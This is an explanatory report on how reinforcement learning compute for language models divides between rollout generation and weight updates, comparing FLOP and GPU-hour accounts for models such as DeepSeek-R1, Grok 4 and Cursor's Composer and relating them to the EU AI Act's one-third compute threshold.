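# Whether rollout-generation compute measures reinforcement learning's influence on a model

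## What happens in a reinforcement learning run, and where does the compute go?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human-written text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It generates George W. Bush's name, then text about John McCain, an internet gambling law and 2009 beginning on a Thursday. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B generates Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

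The difference comes from post-training, which Lambert divides into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In RLVR, the score comes from an automatic check. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) use the term only for runs in which a program, such as a unit-test suite, an exact-answer match or a theorem prover, produces the score. Developers rely heavily on RLVR to make reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

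RL now takes a sizeable part of the compute used to train such models, and some readers treat the total as a sign of how much of a model's human priors (the concepts, habits and values it learned from human text) survives. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, objected that RL's share of the compute differs from its share of the credit. One commenter answered that if developers spend about as much on RL as on pretraining, "that's quite a lot". Judging between these views requires knowing what the compute does.

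### One step of GRPO

Pretraining uses existing text. The network processes a whole passage at once, and the training program compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that follows. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so every token provides its own training signal. Backpropagation then computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and an optimiser moves the weights slightly in that direction.

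An RL dataset contains prompts and a way to check answers, but no text for the model to copy. The model has to write the text itself in rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task. Each rollout is sampled token by token from the current policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Models usually learn from rollouts through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) report in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* that most open-weight models now train with some variant of GRPO.

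A step starts by drawing a group of rollouts for each prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual number, with 64 for hard jobs such as writing low-level GPU code. A checker then scores every rollout. (*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model here, so that run was not RLVR in the strict sense, but the rest of the step is the same.) The training program compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group to get the rollout's advantage:

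$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a problem. Two are correct and receive a reward of 1, and six are wrong and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero.

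Next the trainer runs the sampled text back through the network, all the tokens of a rollout at once, and computes a gradient by a forward and a backward pass. In its simplest form the weights move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{L_i}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid q, y_{i,<t})$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $G$ the number of rollouts in the group, $y_{i,t}$ the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$, $L_i$ that rollout's length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$. The update raises the log-probability of every token in the above-average rollouts and lowers it in the below-average ones, in proportion to the advantage. All tokens of a rollout share one advantage, at least when the reward judges only the outcome. A correct solution that spent a page in a blind alley has the blind alley reinforced along with the rest.

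The full objective adds a clip, which limits the update once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated the samples. *DeepSeekMath* took only one update from each batch, so the two versions were the same and the clip had no effect. It also applied a penalty, with a weight of 0.04, for KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference copy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

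The optimiser updates the weights, the sampling machines receive them, and the run samples again. Fresh samples can improve training. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, drawing them all beforehand from the starting model or continually from the model in training. Both did about equally well early on, but continual sampling later did clearly better because the model in training had by then diverged from the one that supplied the fixed set. For speed, large runs don't always sample entirely from the latest weights. In the scheme that Chen and colleagues describe as the open-source default, the trainer sends new weights to the sampling machines while rollouts are still in progress, so a single rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

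### Do rollouts update the weights?

Sampling rollouts does not by itself update a model's weights. Generating each token takes a forward pass, which reads the weights without changing them, so they would be the same even after a year of sampling.

The remark is misleading about the sampled tokens. The sum above runs over those tokens, and without them the trainer has no gradient to compute. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as the stage that produces the training data for the current update. Rollouts thus serve the same role as web pages in pretraining. *DeepSeekMath* shows the similarity to ordinary training by writing supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as one formula. The two differ in where the text comes from and in the number that multiplies each token's gradient.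 That number is always 1 for text that humans selected, while for a rollout it can vary in size and sign.

Some rollouts are wasted. When all the rollouts in a group get the same score, the group gives no reward signal, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that it has still used its full sampling budget. (If the trainer keeps such a group, a KL penalty can still move the weights a little.) In a coding run with the model GLM-5, Chen and colleagues found that on average 55% of the problems were so easy that all 16 rollouts passed. In another run, with a Qwen model, they launched more rollouts than the trainer needed and dropped the unfinished and failed ones as soon as the batch was full, which meant dropping 60% of the rollouts launched. The share of sampled tokens lost could be higher or lower than 60%, because the unfinished rollouts tended to be long ones but were cut off before they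 ended.

### Counting operations

Researchers usually measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. The standard estimates need only N, the number of active parameters, which are the weights used to process a given token. In many recent models, N is a fraction of the total number of parameters. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Chen and colleagues used in several runs, has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion for each token.

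In a forward pass, each active weight multiplies a number, and the product is added to a running sum. These two operations per weight come to about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active weights. The backward pass takes about 4N more, because it computes how the loss depends on both the inputs and the weights of each layer. Training on a token therefore takes about 6N FLOP. Besta and colleagues, adding up the layers of a transformer, the architecture these models share, also find that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many as the forward pass alone.

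Sampling needs only the forward pass, and a cache of intermediate results avoids reprocessing earlier tokens, so each sampled token takes about 2N FLOP. With 22 billion active parameters, a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to sample and about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ to train on. The trainer runs its own forward pass because the backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer, which the sampling machines do not keep. A token that a run both samples and trains on takes about 8N FLOP in total, a quarter of which is sampling.

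These rules leave out some of the compute. A KL penalty requires a forward pass of the reference model over every rollout, which adds about 2N per token if that model is the same size. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well a partial rollout will turn out. Besta and colleagues note that the critic doubles the training compute, and *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO partly to eliminate the critic.

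Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it, also takes more compute as the context grows. Besta and colleagues estimate that it adds roughly 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token in a forward pass, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. For a conventional transformer with a width of 4,096, this addition equals the 2N operations at a context of about 49,000 tokens. Two of the runs that Chen and colleagues describe allowed rollouts longer than that. Attention increases sampling and training compute by about the same proportion, so it raises the total but barely changes the ratio between them.

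### Counting machine time

A developer pays for chips by the hour, whether or not they are busy, and a chip performs far fewer operations in an hour of sampling than in an hour of training. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can use them. In training, it can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens, because the whole text is already available. In sampling, it can't start token 501 until it has generated token 500, so for each token in a rollout it fetches all the active weights and performs only two operations with each.

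A current data-centre chip can perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Fetching a two-byte weight therefore takes as long as 400 operations, but a single rollout performs only two operations with that weight, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Engineers call this being bound by memory bandwidth. Sampling many rollouts at once reduces the idle time because they share each fetch, and on these figures about 200 rollouts would keep the chip busy. But each rollout needs its own cache of intermediate results, which takes up memory, grows with the rollout's length and must also be read from memory at each step. Chen and colleagues note that cache space limits the number of concurrent rollouts, so fewer fit as a model learns to reason at greater length.

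Waiting also uses up chip time. A group is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes, and in a coding task the chips may also wait for a test environment to start up. In the Qwen run with the 60% discard rate, Chen and colleagues gave 192 GPUs to sampling and 64 to training. The trainer was still idle 30% of the time, and its utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic capacity in use, was 10.5%. Sampling was the bottleneck even though it had three times the hardware and takes a third as many operations per token as training. The run also used an 8-bit number format for sampling and a 16-bit one for training, as is common, and a plain FLOP count does not distinguish between the two.

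Rollout generation can therefore account for most of a run's compute in GPU-hours but not in FLOP. Gholipour and colleagues warn that clock time, accelerator-hours, generated tokens and money are not interchangeable measures, since a method can save tokens and take longer. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires multiplying by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. An analyst who assumes the utilisation of a pretraining run will overestimate how many operations the sampling machines performed.

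### What "influence" can mean

All of these units measure effort. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts pretraining, which computes a loss on every token, with this kind of RL, which gets a single number, often just pass or fail, at the end of a long rollout. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's weights can store about 3 bits per token of its training text, assuming a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens. That is about 30,000 times as many bits per token as a pass-or-fail result provides over a 10,000-token rollout. This is only a rough guide, because it compares a model's storage capacity with a training signal.

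Byrnes concluded from such arguments that RLVR might use half of all training compute and supply 0.01% of the information, and that its share of the changes to the weights would be about as small unless the learning rates differed drastically. A commenter disputed the inference from little information to small weight changes, arguing that a successful rollout raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining on the same text would, so each token still contributes a gradient. The commenter then partly withdrew the objection, because they had counted information per token and Byrnes had counted it per rollout. Even so, a reward that carries little information can change the weights a lot, because the size of an update also depends on the learning rate and the optimiser.

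Measuring "influence" therefore requires defining it, and three definitions are in use. The most literal is how far the weights moved, measured as either the size of the difference between the base model's weights and the trained model's, or the number of weights that changed. Neither measure accounts for which weights changed or what they do.

One can measure change in the output distribution by computing the KL divergence of the trained model's next-token probabilities $p$ from the base model's $p_0$, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$, where $x$ runs over the possible next tokens, and averaging it over many contexts. The result depends heavily on which contexts are chosen. A model can stay close to its base on encyclopaedia articles and depart from it sharply on competition problems, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on.

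Most people who ask about RL's influence mean how it changes which tasks the model can complete and how the model tends to behave, for example when cheating would pass the test. This change can be large even when the other measures of influence are small. Byrnes gives an invented example in which pretraining raises the chance of completing a task to 0.1% and RL raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, pretraining supplied 322 bits and RL about 10. For anyone who wants to use the model, those 10 bits are the difference between a model that almost always fails at the task and one that usually succeeds.

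Another commenter under the post argued that pretraining fills a model with facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, which take up a lot of information but have almost no bearing on whether the model is safe. Dispositions such as goals and general habits of reasoning may take up very little, just as a complete RL training script fits in 500 lines of Python, and RL could alter exactly these. Byrnes agreed about the pastry but argued that pretraining also contributes to goals. He said that a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat already has something close to a goal, and that once the model can use tools, the same expectation can turn into an action. He conceded that he knew of no way to bound from first principles how quickly RL dilutes the niceness that earlier training instils, and pointed to the empirical data instead.

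## What have developers and analysts reported about RL compute?

Developers of closed models rarely state how much compute they used for RL. When they do, they usually give a ratio, such as ten times as much as for the previous model or as much as for pretraining, without stating the unit. Absolute figures come mainly from open-weight models and outside estimates.

### DeepSeek-R1 and other open models

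The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, having built it from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so by the 6N rule its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

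DeepSeek's first paper on R1 contained no such accounting. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, from a research organisation that tracks AI training, reconstructed the total from the parts of the run. Graphs in the paper pointed to about 8,000 updates and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not state the batch size, so Epoch carried over what it took to be the settings of DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions per step with 64 rollouts each. The product of these numbers is about 2 trillion generated tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that makes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 20% of V3's pretraining. (The 8 covers generation and the backward pass but no separate forward pass in the trainer.)

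Epoch warned that the batch could easily have been half as large, which would halve the result. The estimate also covers only the first RL phase, which produced the model R1-Zero. R1 went through a second phase, and Epoch suggested doubling the figure to be conservative. Its final estimate of the cost was about $1 million for R1, on top of about $5 million for pretraining V3.

DeepSeek's later figures are much lower. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company reports about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 147,000 for R1 as a whole. It also reports 512 rollouts per step, where Epoch had assumed 65,536. Even if the chips had run the whole time at the peak speed Epoch uses for them, 101,000 GPU-hours would come to about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Epoch's estimate for the same phase. R1's entire training used about 6% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining.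 The 20% figure is therefore probably several times too high, and analyses that use it as a baseline probably contain the same error.

In a later article, Epoch AI tried to work out how much RL compute the leading reasoning models had used, and also covered two other open models. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch converted to about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch multiplied 90 steps by 64 problems, 8 rollouts and a guessed 10,000 tokens per rollout to get about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining. Both models scored well on benchmarks. But before RL, both had been fine-tuned on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so some of the RL that made them good reasoners was done on another company's model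 and isn't counted in either total.

Percentages like these also depend on the base model's pretraining compute. An RL run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP would be about 20% of V3's pretraining compute but 1.5% of Llama 3.1 405B's, which was about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

RL can use most of a small project's compute, even where its ratio to pretraining compute is unknown. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an open recipe for training a 9-billion-parameter search agent. Supervised fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours and RL about 1,536. RL ran for 100 updates, each with 16 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 12,800 rollouts. This averages about seven GPU-minutes per rollout, including the compute used for the updates.

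### OpenAI and xAI

When OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and the compute the model spends on thinking. A chart from the launch broadcast plots o3 and its predecessor, o1, against training compute. Epoch AI argues that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone, because the first version of o1 on the chart scores around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with about ten thousand times less compute than o3, and a model with so little total training would have solved almost nothing.

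o3's RL probably took ten times as much compute as o1's, but OpenAI has not disclosed either figure. Epoch used R1 as a stand-in for o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores, but acknowledged that their sizes and training efficiency probably differed. It also said that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute for these models.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months if pretraining compute stayed constant. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave rough dollar figures in a January 2025 essay that Epoch quotes. He wrote that spending $1 million instead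 of $0.1 million on the RL stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch could not tell whether he had a particular model in mind.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and a slide at the July 2025 launch suggested that the model had received as much RL as pretraining. No developer had claimed so much before. However, "pretraining scale" could mean that RL used as much total compute as pretraining, or only that it ran on a cluster of the size used for pretraining.

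The other launch claims use different baselines for Grok 4. The Information reported that xAI had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to R&D World, Musk claimed ten times more training than Grok 3 and 100 times more than Grok 2, while co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. xAI also wrote that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient, and that the run used over ten times more compute than before. It did not explain whether the tenfold increase included the efficiency gain. If so, the number of operations may have grown less than twofold.

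### Is Grok 4's parity in FLOP or GPU-time?

If the slide did mean equal total compute for RL and pretraining, the unit is most likely GPU-time, since that is what a company schedules and pays for. RL would then use fewer operations than pretraining, because sampling uses GPUs much less efficiently.

xAI's prices for using the model offer one way to guess how many fewer. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading input uses the chips much as pretraining does, while writing output is sampling, and both take about 2N operations per token. Since the provider's main cost is machine time, the fivefold price difference suggests that a sampled token occupies the chips about five times as long. If pretraining took three months on 100,000 H100s, it used perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same machine time spent on RL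 would come to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This inference from prices is weak because prices also depend on margins and competition. It also treats the whole RL run as sampling, although the updates can use the chips nearly as efficiently as pretraining does. If sampling took three-quarters of the GPU-time at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, and the updates ran at full pretraining utilisation, RL would have used 40% as many operations as pretraining. Idle trainers, like those Chen and colleagues measured, would lower that figure.

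Epoch had considered a fivefold gap in utilisation for R1 and called it unrealistic. V3's pretraining ran at about 23% of peak, so the RL would have had to run at about 5% for its GPU-hours to equal pretraining's. But V3 is unusual because its attention mechanism does much more arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so the chips sit idle less during long generations. Epoch also assumed rollouts averaging 4,000 tokens, while the argument about Grok 4 assumes 10,000 to 50,000, and fewer rollouts of that length can run at once.

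The total GPU time used to train Grok 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that all of the training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but cautions that xAI's public statements are vague. Three months of pretraining on 100,000 GPUs would take about 216 million GPU-hours. If RL used the same amount of GPU time, the total would be 432 million, so these assumptions and Epoch AI's estimate cannot both be right.

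### Cursor's claims for Composer

In February 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled RL 20 times further than for its first coding model, using the same pretrained model. It also reported that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor does not name the base model or say what units it used. Post-training can include training other than RL, but Cursor's emphasis on RL suggests that RL made up most of the post-training compute.

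RL's share of compute is harder to determine for Cursor's next model, Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset, a short phase of supervised fine-tuning and then RL, but gives no compute total for any of them. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor employee Lee Robinson said roughly a quarter of the "pretraining" came from the base model and Cursor did the rest through fine-tuning and continued training. Since fine-tuning is not pretraining, he presumably meant a quarter of the compute for the whole model. A Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduced also credits Cursor with continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training".

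Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's compute went to "additional training and RL". BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a less reliable source, adds that Cursor's chart splits the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The 85% is at most an upper limit on RL's share, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor followed its Composer 2 recipe, which includes continued pretraining, and Cursor has not published a breakdown of the 85%.

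### What the totals include

| Model | Date | Source | Figure | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | Dec 2024 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 5,000, against 2,664,000 for pretraining | GPU-hours | Developer |
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL phase | Early 2025 | Epoch AI | 6 × 10²³, about 20% of pretraining | FLOP | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL phase | Sept 2025 | DeepSeek, in *Nature* | 101,000 | GPU-hours | Developer |
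| o3 | Apr 2025 | OpenAI | About ten times o1 | Not given | Developer |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, RL | 2025 | Epoch AI | 140,000 hours; about 10²³ FLOP | GPU-hours and FLOP | Hours from developer, FLOP estimated |
| Phi-4-reasoning, RL | 2025 | Epoch AI | 4 × 10¹⁹ | FLOP | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4, RL | July 2025 | xAI | "Pretraining scale" | Not given | Developer |
| Grok 4, all training | Undated | Epoch AI | 246 million hours; $490 million | GPU-hours and money | Outside estimate |
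| Composer 1.5, post-training | Feb 2026 | Cursor | More than the base model's pretraining | Not given | Developer |
| Composer 2.5, further training and RL | May 2026 | Cursor | 85% of all compute | Not given | Developer |
| Glasseek, RL | Oct 2026 | *Glasseek* | 1,536, against 240 for fine-tuning | GPU-hours | Developer |

These rows do not all cover the same work. Epoch included generation in its estimate for R1, but for Phi-4-reasoning it used 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which covers only training. Adding 2 for sampling would raise that estimate by a third. GPU-hours normally include sampling if the developer counts every machine involved. Cursor ran Composer 2's sampling through another company, Fireworks AI, on clusters in the United States and Europe. It is unclear whether Cursor's percentages for later models include such machines.

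Estimates of RL compute often omit scoring. Epoch noted that DeepSeek sometimes used another language model to grade answers, but the formula for R1 has no term for the grader. Cursor ran its coding tasks on CPUs in four regions, with hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines per cluster. A total in GPU-hours would omit this CPU work.

The two main units give different measurements when a run discards rollouts. Multiplying updates by batch size counts only the rollouts the trainer received, while GPU-hours also include the compute used to generate the discarded ones. In the run where Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts, the first method would count only the other 40%.

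Converting hours to operations adds another error. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Epoch assumed 30% utilisation, which is typical of large pretraining runs, and used the chip's 16-bit speed although Nvidia had generated the rollouts in 8-bit. At the 10.5% utilisation that Chen and colleagues measured on their trainer, the same 140,000 hours would come to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a third of Epoch's figure. Cursor's run used 4-bit arithmetic in parts of the forward pass and 8-bit in the backward pass, so even an exact count of its operations would combine operations of different precision.

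Few compute totals include failed runs and experiments. Epoch left them out of its estimates for R1 and GPT-5. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, shows how much they can add. Post-training took about nine days, during which the developers repeated each stage to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs used about 36,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 9,200 for a single run. RL also needed several experiments, because there is less theory to guide the choice of settings. Testing the checkpoints took a larger share of compute than in pretraining.

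When a model is trained on another model's output, its compute figures can entirely leave out the RL that shaped that output. DeepSeek gave V3 some of its reasoning ability by training it on output from an R1-series model. DeepSeek lists 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, with no separate entry for training the R1-series model. Epoch raised the same difficulty about GPT-5, saying it is unclear whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated data for it.

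### The European one-third test

European regulators use a compute ratio to judge how much a model has changed. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold, according to its *General FAQ*.

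Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fixed thresholds for when a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives them as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines a model's size with the number of training examples. That reasoning fits pretraining better than RL, where the model generates its own examples and the trainer may discard many of them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's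 Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

Rollouts probably count towards the one-third threshold, because recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, in the computation used for training. Generating data does not update the model's weights, so the recital does not limit the count to operations that do. The guidelines' annex gives two ways to estimate compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. These can give different results for RL because the hardware method depends on the utilisation the provider assumes.

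If Cursor's statement about Composer 1.5 is true when compute is measured in FLOP, that model is far above the one-third threshold. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL stage, at under 1%, is far below it, even though the finished model's benchmark scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1. A company that used as much GPU-time for RL as the original developer used for pretraining could be below the threshold if its RL performed 20% as many operations as pretraining, or above it if its RL performed 40% as many.

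## Is most RL compute spent on generating rollouts?

Generating rollouts usually takes most of an RL run's time, but usually not most of its operations. In published measurements, sampling takes between about half and 95% of the time, but in a simple run it performs only about a quarter of the FLOP. The unit therefore matters if rollouts are left out of a compute total on the ground that sampling changes no weights. For the same run, leaving them out could remove 90% of a total in GPU-hours but only 25% of a total in FLOP.

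### Share of time

Generating rollouts takes the largest share of time on tasks with long answers. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) timed GRPO runs on 32-billion-parameter models, using the open-source RL software veRL. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per rollout, generation took 91% of the time for a maths model and 84% for a code model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

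GPUs are idle for some of the time spent generating rollouts. In a maths run on 64 GPUs, the update couldn't start until the longest rollout in the batch had finished, and in one step the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the sampling phase. The average rollout in that run also grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so a measurement taken early in a run may understate the share of time the whole run spends on rollouts.

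*SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of up to 70% for rollouts of 16,000 tokens. The abstract calls this a share of total training time, but the paper later says that rollouts can consume 70% of "the computational resources". Only the first description fits the paper's explanation that limited memory bandwidth and waiting make sampling slow, because both add time without adding operations. The paper's chart of time per phase comes from a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters and a limit of 4,000 tokens, so it doesn't measure the 16,000-token case.

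Gholipour and colleagues quote earlier measurements that put sampling's share at roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, all from synchronous training, in which the update waits for the rollouts. In their own synchronous test, based on records of requests to a production service, sampling took 49% of the average step over the first 60 steps, and 58% in a variant with longer reasoning. They attribute the lower shares to shorter answers.

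Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, found that even for a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters trained on four A40 GPUs, rollouts took at least 50% of training time at various batch sizes. Above a certain batch size, sampling time rose in proportion to the number of rollouts. This is consistent with extra rollouts adding little time until they use up the chip's idle capacity.

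The rollout share is also high for agents, which act over many turns. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and spent about 95% of the training time on rollouts. Each prompt had eight rollouts of up to 30 turns, or about 240 calls to the model.

### Share of operations

Sampling a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, so if the trainer uses every sampled token once, sampling makes up 2/(2 + 6), or 25%, of the operations. The other 75% is the update fraction, which is update compute divided by all RL compute.

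Discarding rollouts raises sampling's share, because a discarded token costs 2N to generate and nothing to train on. If the run discards a share $d$ of its sampled tokens, the sampling share is

$$\frac{2}{2+6(1-d)}$$

The sampling share exceeds one half only when $d$ is more than two-thirds. In the Qwen run described earlier, Chen and colleagues dropped 60% of the rollouts they launched. If those rollouts contained 60% of the tokens, sampling took 45% of the operations. Zhai and Wang found that in about 40% of their groups, every rollout got the same reward. If a trainer dropped exactly those groups and all rollouts were the same length, sampling would take about 36% of the operations.

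Most other additions lower sampling's share of compute. The reference model for a KL penalty and a learned reward model that judges only the finished answer each add about 2N FLOP per token if they are the same size as the policy. According to Besta and colleagues, this kind of reward model needs a single forward pass over the whole rollout. Each of these passes takes as many operations as sampling did, but far less time.

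Let $m$ be the number of such passes over every sampled token, and $k$ the number of times the trainer goes through each rollout it keeps. The share becomes

$$\frac{2}{2+2m+6k(1-d)}$$

If the reference model processes every sampled token even once, sampling can't exceed half of the operations, however many rollouts the trainer discards. If it processes only the rollouts that the trainer keeps, the discarded fraction $d$ above which sampling exceeds half rises from two-thirds to three-quarters.

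PPO's critic needs a forward pass to score the rollouts and must then be trained. If the policy, critic, reward model and reference model are all the same size, each token takes 2N operations for sampling, 6N for the three scoring passes and 12N for training the policy and critic. Sampling is therefore 10% of the operations.

LoRA has the opposite effect. It freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the backward pass can skip most of the weight gradients and takes about 2N instead of 4N.

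| Set-up | Sampling's share of FLOP |
|---|---|
| Trainer uses every token once | 25% |
| Same, with LoRA | 33% |
| Same as the first row, plus a reference model | 20% |
| Plus a reference model and a reward model | 17% |
| PPO with critic, reward and reference models | 10% |
| Trainer uses every token twice | 14% |
| Trainer discards 60% of tokens | 45% |
| Trainer discards 90% of tokens | 77% |

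These figures assume all the models are the same size. They also leave out attention, which in a conventional transformer raises sampling and training compute by about the same proportion.

A process-based reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution, can require many forward passes for each rollout. A language model that writes out its judgement before giving a score must also generate tokens. Both are reward evaluation rather than rollout generation, even though the chips do the same kind of computation.

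### The operations in DeepSeek-R1's training

Epoch AI's estimate of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's first RL phase seems to fit the simple formula. Multiplying 37 billion active parameters by 2 trillion tokens and by 8 FLOP gives 5.9 × 10²³. If 2 of those 8 FLOP were for sampling and 6 for training, updates would account for about three-quarters of the total, or 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

But Epoch AI's 8 consists of 4 for sampling and 4 for the backward pass, so only half of its estimated total is update compute. Epoch doubled the usual 2 for sampling because the model's unusual attention mechanism keeps a compressed cache of earlier tokens, which saves memory but takes extra arithmetic to generate each token. Epoch calculates that attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model at a context of around 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. The trainer can decompress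 the cache and use a calculation that takes fewer operations, so Epoch left the training figure unchanged.

Epoch's formula doesn't include a separate forward pass in the trainer. Adding one brings the total to 10 FLOP per parameter per token, of which sampling is 40%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a stage between sampling and training in which a reference model and any learned reward model process the finished rollouts. The run produced R1-Zero using rewards from rule-based checks, so that stage needed only the reference model. Including its forward pass brings the total to 12 FLOP, of which sampling is a third.

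Even a third may be slightly high for rollouts of 4,000 tokens, because the average token has only 2,000 tokens before it. Halving the estimate for attention lowers sampling's share to about 27%. But rollouts vary in length and the long ones contain more of the tokens, so the true share is probably between 27% and a third, or higher if the rollouts were much longer than Epoch assumed.

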